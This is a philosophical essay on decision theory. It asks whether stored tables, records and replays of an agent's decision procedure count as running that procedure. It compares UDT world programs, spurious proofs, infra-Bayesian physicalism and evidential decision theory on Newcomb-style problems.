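None of the three authors discusses stored tables, so the second and third programs below, and the verdicts on them, extend their method to a new case. As with f, agent() here takes one of four inputs. All three programs share a piece of code that fills the boxes and pays the agent:

```
def payoff(prediction):
    box_b = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
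    if agent(newcomb) == 1:
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

In the first program, the predictor calls the agent. In the second, someone compiles a table by calling the agent on every input, and the predictor reads one row. In the third, the entry is written in as a literal constant.

```
def call_world():
    return payoff(agent(newcomb))

def table_world():
    table = {}
    for x in [bills, twin, driver, newcomb]:
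        table[x] = agent(x)
    return payoff(table[newcomb])

def literal_world():
    return payoff(1)
```

In the call program, if agent(newcomb) = 1, the prediction is 1, box B holds $1,000,000 and the agent takes only that box, so the program returns $1,000,000. If agent(newcomb) = 2, the prediction is 2, box B is empty and the program returns $1,000. Both proofs use only the text of the world program and would work for any agent that returns 1 or 2.

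In the table program, the last pass of the loop sets table[newcomb] to agent(newcomb). Replacing table[newcomb] with agent(newcomb) in the final line gives the final line of the call program, and the same two conditionals follow. The proof also needs the fact that the agent returns something on the other three inputs, because otherwise the loop would never finish. It doesn't matter what the agent returns on them, since nothing reads those rows.

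In the literal program, the prediction is 1 whichever action the agent supposes. One-boxing implies winnings of $1,000,000 and two-boxing implies $1,001,000. If the literal were 2, the winnings would be $0 and $1,000 respectively.

| World program | Provable winnings if the agent one-boxes | Provable winnings if it two-boxes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor calls the agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one-boxes |
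| Predictor reads a table that the program compiled | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one-boxes |
| Predictor reads the literal 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | two-boxes |
| Predictor reads the literal 2 | $0 | $1,000 | two-boxes |

The output record works like the table, except that a single call replaces the loop. For the replay, the program would store every state of the agent's run and later display the last one. The agent can prove that if it returns 2, the display reads 2. It probably can't prove anything about what the earlier states would have been, but it doesn't need to. This removes a difficulty FDT had with replays, which was that supposing a different answer didn't determine which steps would have led to it.

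An agent can establish its connection to agent2() by comparing the two pieces of code and proving that they return the same output, without knowing what that output is. It can't do this with a numeral such as 1, because proving that 1 equals agent(newcomb) means proving that it will one-box. It can establish that connection only by predicting its own choice.

In a comment on his later post *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov suggests that an agent controls an event if it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given an assumption about its own decision. The compiled entry meets both conditions, but the literal fails the first because the agent can read it directly from the program.

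### Does the literal program leave something out?

The predictor's table could be identical in the last two programs, but whether it depends on the agent varies with whether the world program includes how the table was made.

A critic could call this a defect. A program that begins this morning, with the table already written, can be accurate about everything that happens from then on, and it seems arbitrary that dependence should vanish because somebody started the description a day late. The late start is also expensive. Suppose a clerk wants to put a correct literal into the program that the agent reads. If the clerk writes 1, the agent two-boxes and the entry is wrong. If the clerk writes 2, the agent two-boxes and the entry is right. The only correct literal is therefore 2, and the agent leaves with $1,000. With the compiling step included, it would have had $1,000,000. (A literal 1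 could be a true copy of some earlier answer, but only if the agent gave that answer when it had a different world program, so it isn't a record of f on today's input.)

The best defence is that starting the program late would spoil the ordinary Newcomb problem too. If the program begins after the predictor has left, it contains the contents of box B as a literal, even if she made her prediction by running the agent a minute earlier. Two-boxing then wins by $1,000 whatever the literal is, which is the argument for two-boxing under causal decision theory. Anyone who uses world programs to justify one-boxing is therefore already committed to programs that start before the prediction. Dai's programs describe whole universes, so they include yesterday's run as well as today's table.

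The literal program implies that the entry would be the same whatever the agent did. That is a definite claim about the entry's origin, which is correct for a table known to come from dice but too strong for an agent that has no idea where the table came from. Dai's framework has a better way to represent this ignorance, because it lets an agent assign probabilities to several world programs at once. An agent that divides its probability between the table program and the literal program should one-box whenever the table program gets more than 0.1%, the same threshold as for an unreliable record. The literal program therefore correctly represents what an agent knows only if the agent is nearly certain that its own procedure had nothing to do with the entry.

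Still, including the origin doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the dependence. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a case, based on a problem from the researcher Gary Drescher, in which an agent's power puts it at a disadvantage. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do from the standard axioms of set theory, which are very strong, but only considers proofs up to a certain length. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms about whole numbers, but can search without limit.

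The predictor's search is finite, so its outcome can be proved in arithmetic by reproducing each step. If she predicts one-boxing, the agent can prove that box B is full and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so it two-boxes. If she predicts two-boxing, the agent can prove that two-boxing yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it also two-boxes. The predictor can prove all of this, so she leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

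The post then swaps the two kinds of power, giving the agent the stronger axioms and the limited search. The agent can now prove that the predictor will be right about it, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. The agent before the swap is the published example most similar to the agent that reads a literal. The predictor's code refers to that earlier agent throughout, but the agent can work out the predictor's answer in advance and treats it as a fixed number.

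A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be correct there, because the agent's axioms can't establish that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, so the agent has no proof that she is reliable. This is a reasonable defence of the agent's choice. But the commenter also worries that the agent can prove that one-boxing yields nothing and can't prove that it yields $1,000,000. Someone who knows that the predictor's axioms are sound would say that one-boxing would have yielded $1,000,000.

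### Spurious proofs

The "if" of formal logic creates a more serious problem for the whole approach. Suppose an agent in the call program will two-box. Then "if the agent one-boxes, it gets nothing" is true, because the agent doesn't one-box. Nesov points out that if the agent's search turned up this statement first, along with the correct statement that two-boxing yields $1,000, the agent would compare the two figures and two-box. Its choice would make the first half of the misleading statement false, and so the whole statement true. A proof of such a statement is called spurious. It contains no error, but it doesn't show what one-boxing would achieve.

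Slepnev's original argument rules this out only if the agent searches long enough to also find the natural proof and derive the contradiction between the two. How long that takes depends on the world program and the search order.

A literal copy of the agent's output can lead to spurious proofs if the agent's axioms also include a guarantee from the clerk that the entry for x* equals agent(newcomb). The literal program alone does not cause this problem, because nothing in it connects the numeral to the agent. If the agent has the guarantee but not the numeral, it can prove the same conditionals as in the table program, and it one-boxes. If it has only the numeral, it can prove only the literal program's conditionals, and it two-boxes.

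With both, and with the numeral 1, the agent can prove that it will one-box. "The agent two-boxes" then contradicts its axioms, so it can prove every conditional that begins that way, including that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, that it yields nothing, and that it yields a trillion dollars. Its choice now depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it first finds the proof that two-boxing yields nothing and stops there, it will one-box, as guaranteed, but if it first finds a proof of one of the larger figures, it will two-box and make the guarantee false.

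A replay seems to threaten this view even more, because a written-out recording amounts to a proof of what the agent returned. Each stored state follows from the previous one by the agent's own code, so the proof doesn't need a clerk's guarantee. But a complete recording can't appear inside the world program that the recorded agent was reading. The recording's first state would have to contain that program, which would contain the recording, so the recording would be longer than itself. Slepnev met the same obstacle when he tried to give an agent a proof about its own response to that proof. He avoided it by giving the agent a short program that generates the proof. For a replay, the obvious short program is one that runs the agent and stores its states, but then the world program would again contain a call to the agent.

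Spurious proofs can also arise with no record at all. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted in 2012, describes a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent receives a proof from a separate proof searcher. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the statement "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5", and suppose the searcher looks only for a proof of X. The reasoning then goes as follows:

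1. If X has a proof, the searcher finds it and the agent takes action 1.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because the agent takes no other action.
3. So if X has a proof, X is true, and the formal system can itself prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can prove X.
5. So X has a proof, the searcher finds it, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

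Every step is valid, so correct mathematics can lead an agent to the worse action, and the agent can't safely rely on just any source of it. Slepnev adds that this could happen by accident. If the branch that pays 10 involves a long calculation, the natural proof has to work through it, while the spurious proof can ignore it and may be much shorter.

### Playing chicken

Nesov found a repair, which appears in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The oracle is an imaginary device that determines at once whether any given statement has a proof. Before it compares actions, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe.

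Suppose that in the call program the system proved that one-boxing yields $42. It also proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and from the two figures together it would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would then one-box, and the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, this can't happen, so $1,000,000 is the only figure it proves for one-boxing. The same argument applies to the figures for the table and literal programs. In his 2012 post, Nesov describes a version without an oracle, in which the agent searches for proofs about its own decision for a limited number of steps. The agent's designer has to know in advance roughly how long the natural proofs are.

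If the agent's axioms include both the numeral 1 and the clerk's guarantee that it is a true copy, the system proves that the agent won't two-box, so the rule makes the agent two-box. If the numeral is 2, the rule makes it one-box. An agent that plays chicken can therefore never have axioms that include both a correct copy of its present choice and a guarantee that the copy is correct. It can have the guarantee without the numeral, as in the table program, and the guarantee is enough for it to one-box.

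In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that know the order in which they look for proofs. For each action, such an agent goes through the possible payoffs in some order and accepts the first one for which it finds a proof. Benson-Tilsen proved that an order guarantees the best result in every world of the type he considers if and only if it starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. This works much like playing chicken. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest payoff and end up taking an action whose assigned payoff was false.

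Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might not keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also works poorly for agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent would have to work out what happens given an action to which it assigns probability zero, and the obvious counterpart of playing chicken may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal.

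A spurious conditional can also arise without a proof that the agent won't take the action. The researcher Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length might separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10.

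Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. It also proves that the agent takes action 1, since the proof that triggered the action can be checked. Together these results imply that arithmetic proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. Yet arithmetic is consistent, and the natural judgment is that action 1 would have paid 10. Playing chicken wouldn't prevent this, because arithmetic can't prove that the agent avoids action 1.

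In an online comment in 2025, Nesov wrote that there is still no satisfactory account of how one program's behaviour influences another's when neither program contains the other, except for programs built in particular ways. The table program is one of the easy cases because its text includes the call to the agent. A predictor's actual table has no such text, so the agent has to decide which program describes the table's past before it can begin the proofs.

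## The view that a computation runs wherever its output leaves a physical difference

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed in 2021, an agent has beliefs about how programs' outputs are linked to the physical world. It can learn about those links, so it doesn't have to specify a table's past in advance. The theory defines running a program very permissively. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program returned something else. Running f and depending on f, which the other views distinguish, then become nearly the same thing.

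Kosoy and Appel wanted to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about; they weren't thinking about records. Such an agent has to find its own program in a description of the universe, so it needs a rule for telling which programs a universe runs.

### Beliefs about programs and physics

A hypothesis in this theory covers both physics and computation. The physical state x stands for the whole history of the universe, and different hypotheses may describe it in different terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields. The computational universe y assigns an output to every program. In one computational universe, the program that adds 6288 and 1048 returns 7336, and in another it returns 7337. An agent that hasn't run most programs can't tell which computational universe is correct. (Programs that never finish get an output too. This does no harm, because nothing the agent observes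 could contradict it.)

Kosoy and Appel write Φ for the set of physical states and Γ for the set of computational universes. For the four-input agent, only f's four outputs matter here. Each is one of two options, so Γ has 16 members.

A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about y and x, such as "the screen shows whatever the program returns." This belief rules out every pair in which the number on the screen differs from the one the program returns, but it leaves open which number the screen shows.

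An ordinary Bayesian agent that has no idea what a program returns still assigns a probability to each output. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold a set of probability distributions. If it assumes nothing about an output, the set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for that output, and the agent doesn't treat any of them as more likely than the rest. It finds each policy's worst expected result under any distribution in the set, then picks the policy whose worst expected result is best.

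These sets are essential to the theory. Kosoy explained in online discussion that if an agent holds a single distribution, the formal test implies that more or less every program is always running. An agent that assigns an output a probability of exactly 50% already claims to know something about that output, and under the theory such knowledge counts as a fact that the physical world must contain.

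### Kosoy's test and the bridge transform

Kosoy explained the test informally to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The test compares what the hypothesis implies about the physical world if a program returns 0 with what it implies if the program returns 1. If the two physical worlds have nothing in common, the universe runs the program. If they look the same, the agent can't be sure that it does. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs the program.

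To suppose that the program returns 0, the agent keeps only the distributions in its set that assign zero probability to the output 1. This avoids some of the trouble that FDT has with impossible suppositions. The agent had left both outputs open, so supposing either one doesn't contradict its beliefs.

The bridge transform formalizes the test. It adds a third item, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. Suppose a slip of paper records f(x*) as "one-box", and no other physical fact depends on f. Then α contains the 8 computational universes in which f(x*) is "one-box". A program counts as running if every member of α gives it the same output, so f runs on x* but not on the other three inputs.

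In symbols, the bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x). A distribution belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

- In every triple with a positive probability, y is a member of α.
- Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and ignore α in the rest. Θ must allow the resulting distribution over pairs (y, x).

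Deleting triples can leave probabilities that add up to less than 1. Θ therefore has to allow lowered versions of every distribution it contains.

The second condition means that if the physical facts leave several computational universes open, the agent could swap one for another without contradicting its hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel say that they didn't originally arrive at the definition through this reading, and that they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties.

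### One program and one bit of record

Suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and one physical fact, a record that reads 0 or 1. The agent assumes nothing about which value the program returns.

If the record copies the output, Θ allows only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the output written first. Suppose the record reads 1 but the program isn't running, so that α is {0, 1} and the triple is (1, {0, 1}, 1). If s turns every output into 0, the triple becomes (0, {0, 1}, 1). Θ forbids pairing an output of 0 with a record of 1, so α can't be {0, 1}. If α is {1}, the same s produces an output that isn't in α, so the rule deletes the triple and no forbidden pair is left. So α must be {1}, and the program runs.

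If the record reads 1 whatever the program outputs, Θ allows both (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the outputs now gives a pair that Θ allows, so α can be {0, 1} and the program need not be running. But α can also be {1}. The transform therefore gives no reason to count the program as running, but doesn't rule it out.

Now suppose copying fails 10% of the time. If the output is 0, the record reads 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and if the output is 1, these probabilities are reversed. The two distributions share 0.1 at each reading, so they overlap by 0.2. Kosoy and Appel prove that in a case like this, the overlap is the highest probability the hypothesis allows for the program not running. The program therefore runs with probability at least 0.8.

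The same errors would arise if a clerk copied the output correctly 80% of the time and otherwise wrote down the result of a fair coin toss. Half of the tosses would match the output by luck, so the record would be wrong 10% of the time. The overlap of 0.2 is the share of cases in which the clerk tosses a coin and the record has nothing to do with the program.

| How the record relates to the output | Overlap | Probability that the program runs |
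|---|---|---|
| Always copies it | 0 | 1 |
| Reads 1 regardless | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Copies it with 10% errors | 0.2 | at least 0.8 |
| Always reads the opposite | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the same definition, which depends on how much the physical world reveals about an output, in whatever code. A record that always reads the opposite of the output reveals as much as a true copy, so it counts equally.

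If the predictor fills box B when the record reads "one-box", then an FDT agent that returns "one-box" instead of "two-box" raises the probability of a full box from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent's influence over the box is therefore 0.8, which in this case equals the lowest probability that the program runs.

The figure depends on how detailed the physical description is. Suppose the hypothesis also covers whether the clerk made a mistake. An output of 0 then allows a correct 0 or a mistaken 1, while an output of 1 allows a correct 1 or a mistaken 0. The two outputs share no possibilities, so the overlap falls to zero and the program certainly runs. Kosoy and Appel prove that a more detailed description of the same physics can add to the programs that certainly run but can't remove any.

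### Applying the test to the five artifacts

Kosoy and Appel don't discuss stored answers, so the verdicts below follow from their definition. The closest example comes from Marcus Ogren, who reworked the theory with Kosoy's mathematics in 2025. Ogren says the universe runs 7 × 9 if anyone has ever worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. A grid of objects doesn't calculate anything, so a written answer should also count as running it.

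Suppose first that the physical description covers only the artifact that the predictor consults:

| What the predictor consults | Would it look different if f(x*) were different? | Inputs on which f counts as running |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run of f on x* | yes | x* |
| Compiled table | yes | all four |
| Output record for x* | yes | x* |
| Replay of the run on x* | yes | x* |
| Chance table | no | none |

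On this view, the replay counts as running more computations than the slip of paper does. "The state that f's procedure is in after ten steps on x*" is also the output of a program, and the replay would look different if that output were different. The slip shows only the final answer, which different intermediate steps could have produced.

A record can also show how two answers are related without showing either answer. Suppose a slip records only whether f made the same kind of choice in two problems, where "same" means that f either cooperated with the twin and one-boxed, or did neither. If the slip reads "same", α contains the 8 computational universes in which the two choices match. The connection between the choices then counts as computed, but neither choice does, because α leaves each of them open. This is why the theory uses a set of computational universes instead of a list of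 running programs.

The chance table doesn't count because the dice would have fallen the same way whatever f returned, but this holds only if the hypothesis describes the dice. If the hypothesis includes only the table's agreement with f, and not how the table was made, it allows only matching pairs of table and function, and the chance table counts just as the compiled table does. In practice, though, someone who knows that the table agrees with f has probably checked, which requires running f.

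The test also excludes Putnam's rock, since the rock would go through the same states whatever f returned. Chalmers's requirement about other inputs excludes both the rock and the replay, so anyone who wants to count the replay, but not the rock, as running f can use Kosoy's test instead.

But a description that covers only the artifact is artificial. In the theory, the physical state is the whole history of the universe, and the history of every derived artifact includes the run that produced it. Because of that run, the universe would already look different if f(x*) were different, so the universe runs f on x* even if someone burns the slip. The theory determines which programs the universe runs, but not which object runs them, so it can't be used to decide whether the slip is an instance of f unless the slip is the entire universe.

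### Why the number of copies has no meaning

Kosoy accepts this consequence and told Filan that there is no such thing as the number of copies of a program. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI seem to be running two copies, and moving them into the same room doesn't seem to change that. But it is unclear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors from cosmic rays, also runs two copies, or whether a computer with thicker wires runs more copies than one with thin wires. Kosoy sees no general way to draw the line and concludes that the universe either runs a program on a given input or doesn't.

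This means that a replay of yesterday's run adds nothing to it. There is then no answer to whether the replay is a second instance of f, but the agent can still decide how many boxes to take.

The claim is harder to accept when the program is a person in pain. The theory implies that replaying a recording of a brain in agony a thousand times is no worse than the original agony, unless the replays have further effects. Those who think a thousand identical sufferers are worse than one will reject this. They then have to say how many sufferers there are in the computer that checks every byte, which nobody has done in general.

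### Which answers an agent is responsible for

To evaluate a policy π, the agent supposes that its own program G returns what π prescribes. The simplest rule would apply this supposition to every history the agent could be given, as UDT does. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents behave roughly as FDT recommends in problems like Newcomb's.

Kosoy and Appel reject that rule because it makes the agent responsible for copies with false memories. Someone might run the agent on a made-up history of actions and observations. If the agent always had to allow for this, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn.

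The rule makes the agent responsible for its answer to a history h only if h is a real memory. The history lists past actions and observations. Wherever it records action a after an earlier history g, G(g) = a must hold in every computational universe in α. This means the universe must have run the agent at each earlier point, and the agent must have chosen what it remembers choosing. Any results it remembers getting from its computer must also be correct.

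The rule concerns the sequence of decisions, not physical continuity. Kosoy says an agent that sleeps and wakes with its memories intact still has a continuous history. The order of the runs shouldn't matter either. Suppose yesterday's run on x* included memories of this morning that the predictor had worked out in advance. If the agent then lives through this morning and makes the decisions in those memories, the history is real, and the agent is responsible for yesterday's answer as well as today's.

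Under this rule, the universe can run f on an input in the compiled table without the agent being responsible for that row. Suppose the history for the driver problem includes an earlier decision to promise the driver $1,000, but the agent has never been in a desert. Someone filled in that row by running f directly on the history, promise included. The universe therefore runs f on that input, since the row would be different if f gave a different output. But nothing ever ran the agent at the point where it had to decide whether to promise, so the memory of promising isn't real and the agent isn't responsible for the row.

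The verdict changes if the agent is stranded in the desert and does make the promise. The driver might then read "leave without paying" in the row and leave the agent behind as a result. The agent is responsible for that row even though it never reaches the city, because responsibility under the rule depends on the agent's earlier decisions and not on whether the rescue happened. The agent therefore has a reason to be one that pays.

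Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. They had one mathematical result in its favour and had not yet proved that agents that follow it learn well.

### Ignoring how the answer came about

Block would object that the theory counts a table as running f because of what the table reveals, while he cared about the processing inside it. Kosoy says explicitly that an agent of this kind doesn't care at all how a computation is physically implemented.

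The theory can partly answer this by letting someone who thinks the steps of deliberation matter ask whether the universe runs the programs that output those steps. If the physical description covers only the artifact, the slip fails this stricter test and the replay passes. But a printed log of the same states would also pass, even though nothing happens in it. If thinking requires activity as well as information, asking about more programs won't capture the activity.

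An agent that only has to choose between boxes can ignore this objection, because the predictor would have got a different answer from a log, a replay or a slip if f's output had been different.

### Whether running depends on what the agent believes

A more serious difficulty is that the bridge transform works on a hypothesis, not directly on the world. Suppose an agent is certain in advance that f(x*) is "one-box". Its hypothesis then rules out every computational universe in which f returns "two-box", so every member of α agrees on f(x*). f therefore counts as running on x* even if the physical description contains only a rock.

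Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves. They answer that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned the fact, the world contains the fact. Another agent that knows the first one is rational and uses this theory should then agree that the fact is physically present. They offer this only as a possibility. Kosoy hopes to prove that such agents in the same universe would agree, but this was still a conjecture at the time of the interview.

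Their answer doesn't help with disagreements about a record's origin. One hypothesis might be that the slip copies f(x*), and another that it would have read "one-box" whatever f returned. The test counts the slip as running f only under the first hypothesis. This resembles the difference between a world program that compiles a table and one that contains the answer as a literal. A single slip that reads "one-box" fits both hypotheses, but the agent can look for other evidence, for example by checking whether the same clerk's slips for other agents match what those agents chose.

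A critic in an online discussion with Kosoy granted that the theory is a plausible guess and gives consistent answers, but couldn't see how to reach it from ordinary intuitions about when a physical process reflects a procedure. The critic thought that taking the theory seriously would require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state. Kosoy replied that she judges such theories by whether the mathematics is coherent and elegant, meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. That is a fair standard for choosing a formal definition, but it helps less with the question of whether the slip really runs anything.

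### Programs that might always be running

In the toy case where the record reads 1 regardless, the original theory gave no way to conclude that the program wasn't running. The same is true of every program whose output the agent leaves open. However carefully someone describes the dice and the chance table, a finer description might reveal another detail that varies with f.

This limits what agents can want. If an agent prefers that some program not run, the worst case is always that it does run, and the agent can do nothing to rule that out. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that more running programs never make things worse, which they call the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, an agent can't object to a program just because the program is a person suffering. They call this odd and suggest several responses, including that humans may not be perfect physicalists.

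*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism even without the physicalism. The post describes the infra-Bayesian agent's world as controlled by a malevolent deity. It presents the result as a significant flaw that limits where the whole approach can be applied.

Ogren's 2025 version removes the principle from the physicalist theory by changing the bridge transform. For each hypothesis, it starts from the distributions with the fewest programs running, which are those where α is as large as the hypothesis permits, and adds whatever else is needed to keep the set consistent. When the record reads 1 regardless, the program now definitely isn't running. When copying fails 10% of the time, the probability that the program isn't running is exactly 0.2 instead of at most 0.2. By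 the same reasoning, a chance table on its own definitely doesn't run f. Agents can also prefer that certain programs not run.

The change creates a problem for agents that know very little. In the original version, learning more could only narrow the range of possibilities, but Ogren shows that this is not true of the new version. An agent that knows nothing about how programs relate to physics becomes confident that they are unconnected, and may have to reverse that conclusion when it learns more. So an agent that has no idea where the predictor's slip came from would be sure, without justification, that the slip doesn't run f.

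That confidence needn't affect how many boxes the agent takes. Suppose the agent cares only about money. It gives probability p to the hypothesis that the slip copies f(x*), and the remaining probability to a hypothesis that places no constraint on the slip. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is an empty box whatever the agent does. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 under both hypotheses, while one-boxing is worth p times $1,000,000 overall. The agent should one-box if p is above 0.1%, whichever version of the bridge transform it uses.

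## The view that only correlation matters, and the charge that there is no fact to find

Every theory so far needs to distinguish a record that depends on the agent's choice from one that merely agrees with it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) does not need this distinction. Under EDT, a record matters if the agent would expect it to read differently after choosing one way than after choosing the other, whether or not anything ran f.

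### The evidential calculation

If the predictor is right with probability R about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The agent should therefore one-box whenever R is above 0.5005. If the predictor is more accurate about one group than the other, the agent should one-box whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

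An FDT agent applies the same threshold to a clerk who sometimes miscopies yesterday's result, but only because yesterday's run links the slip to f. An EDT agent applies it to anything the predictor might consult, including a horoscope. Nozick presumed that if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal, in *When to take one box, when to take two*, thinks many people would still take one. EDT also recommends one-boxing, since its expected payoff is $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both.

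R has to be the agent's own estimate, given everything it knows about itself. Neal discusses a game-show contestant who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and that nearly all such students take both boxes. Before she chooses, she can work out that box B is empty. Her choice tells her nothing more about it, so even EDT recommends taking both.

Private knowledge often does less damage than that. In one of Neal's simulations, a predictor with an overall accuracy of 70% sorts people into two equal groups. Each person also knows privately whether they belong to a majority of 80% or a minority of 20%. People in the majority should estimate the predictor's accuracy in their own case at about 73%, and people in the minority at about 56%, both comfortably above the threshold.

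Neal doesn't discuss stored answers, but EDT applies to them directly. If yesterday's run was on x* and nobody made a mistake, R is 1 for the slip, the compiled table and the replay, as it is for a fresh run. For the chance table, one-boxing is no evidence about how the dice fell unless the agent has learned of the match, so an agent who hasn't should take both boxes.

This simplicity is a large advantage. The view needs no account of what it is to compute f, and one rule covers unreliable clerks, half-relevant past games and tables of unknown origin. But it still faces logical difficulties. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski points out that an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove too much about its own actions. If it is certain that it will one-box, the probability of a full box given two-boxing is undefined on the usual definition.

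### The lesion and the clinic's file

Critics think EDT's simplicity leads to the wrong choice in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers have the lesion. Smokers are then 19.6 percentage points more likely to get cancer, so under EDT the expected value of refraining is $195,000 higher than that of smoking. Yet the agent either has the lesion or doesn't, and refraining only deprives it of the pleasure of smoking.

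A record can correlate with an agent's choice without depending on the agent's decision procedure f, as the lesion does in the Smoking Lesion problem. Suppose a certain gene makes people more likely to two-box, and a clinic's file states whether the agent has it. A predictor who reads the file might be right 90% of the time, and so might one who reads a badly copied slip giving the result of yesterday's run of f. Under EDT the agent should one-box against both predictors, and under CDT it should two-box against both. Under FDT it should one-box against the predictor who reads the slip and two-box against the one who reads the file, because f determined the result of the run but not whether the agent has the gene.

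Defenders of EDT reply that such problems are rarer than they look. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that the medical cases would have to be highly unusual, and Schwarz, who prefers CDT, finds their argument convincing. The philosopher Ellery Eells offers another reply, the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence.

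Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same defence can make EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem, but it is hard to see how it could do so with an accurate record of a run on x*. The slip copies the final answer rather than the inclination, so nothing the agent notices about itself beforehand can replace the choice as evidence unless it already settles the choice.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), argues that followers of EDT do better on average even in the lesion problem, since fewer of them smoke and non-smokers are healthier. That is true only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if someone imposed it on a whole population, for instance through education. Imposing EDT would stop people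 smoking but would not change the cancer rate.

This standard also distinguishes between the records. If someone had made everyone a one-boxer before yesterday's runs, the slips would have changed, but the genes in the clinic's files and the dice would not have.

### From a simulation to a trait

If FDT treats the slip and the file so differently, its advice must change somewhere between them. MacAskill argues in the *Critique* that no such point is plausible. He imagines a process that starts as simple as a lesion and gradually becomes more complicated, until it is a predictor who reasons about the agent. At some stage FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, so its advice depends on a tiny physical change.

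MacAskill doesn't use stored answers, but they provide a series with definite steps. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time at every step. In the first three steps, all the errors come from faults in running or copying, so the probability of a full box rises from 10% to 90% if f returns "one-box" instead of "two-box". The figures below show what the agent gains by one-boxing instead of two-boxing.

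| What the predictor consults | Gain under EDT | Gain under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh simulation on x* | $799,000 | $799,000 |
| A cached result for x* | $799,000 | $799,000 |
| A compiled table | $799,000 | $799,000 |
| A record of a similar choice | $799,000 | anything from −$1,000 to $799,000 |
| A trait that correlates with the choice | $799,000 | −$1,000 |

FDT's advice is the same in the first three rows, because a day's delay, a clerk and three spare entries leave the link to f(x*) intact. It can first change in the fourth row. There the predictor has the agent's answer to another problem, x′, which might be Newcomb's problem with different sums in the boxes. Let w be the probability that f's answer to x′ would change along with its answer to x*. The gain from one-boxing is then

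0.8 × w × $1,000,000 − $1,000

and the agent should one-box if w is above 1 in 800. If a full box held only $2,000, w would have to be above 0.625. So the point at which the advice changes depends on the stakes as well as on the record.

As w falls, the gain passes smoothly through zero. The advice flips there, but the two options are then worth the same, so an agent that switches a little too early or too late loses almost nothing. Commenters on the *Critique* make much the same point. Vaniver compares the flip to choosing between two hotels while the more expensive one slowly lowers its price. Demski says the flip happens under any theory that recommends the option with the higher expected value.

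These replies work if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure about it. But suppose that f's answers to x* and x′ either vary together or don't, and that the agent knows which. The gain then drops by $800,000 in a single step. Such a drop is reasonable when something breaks the dependence, as when the clerk's pen runs dry and he has to guess, so that the slip no longer depends on yesterday's run. Between x* and x′, though, the sums in the boxes just get further apart, and a defender of FDT has to explain why one more dollar should make such a difference.

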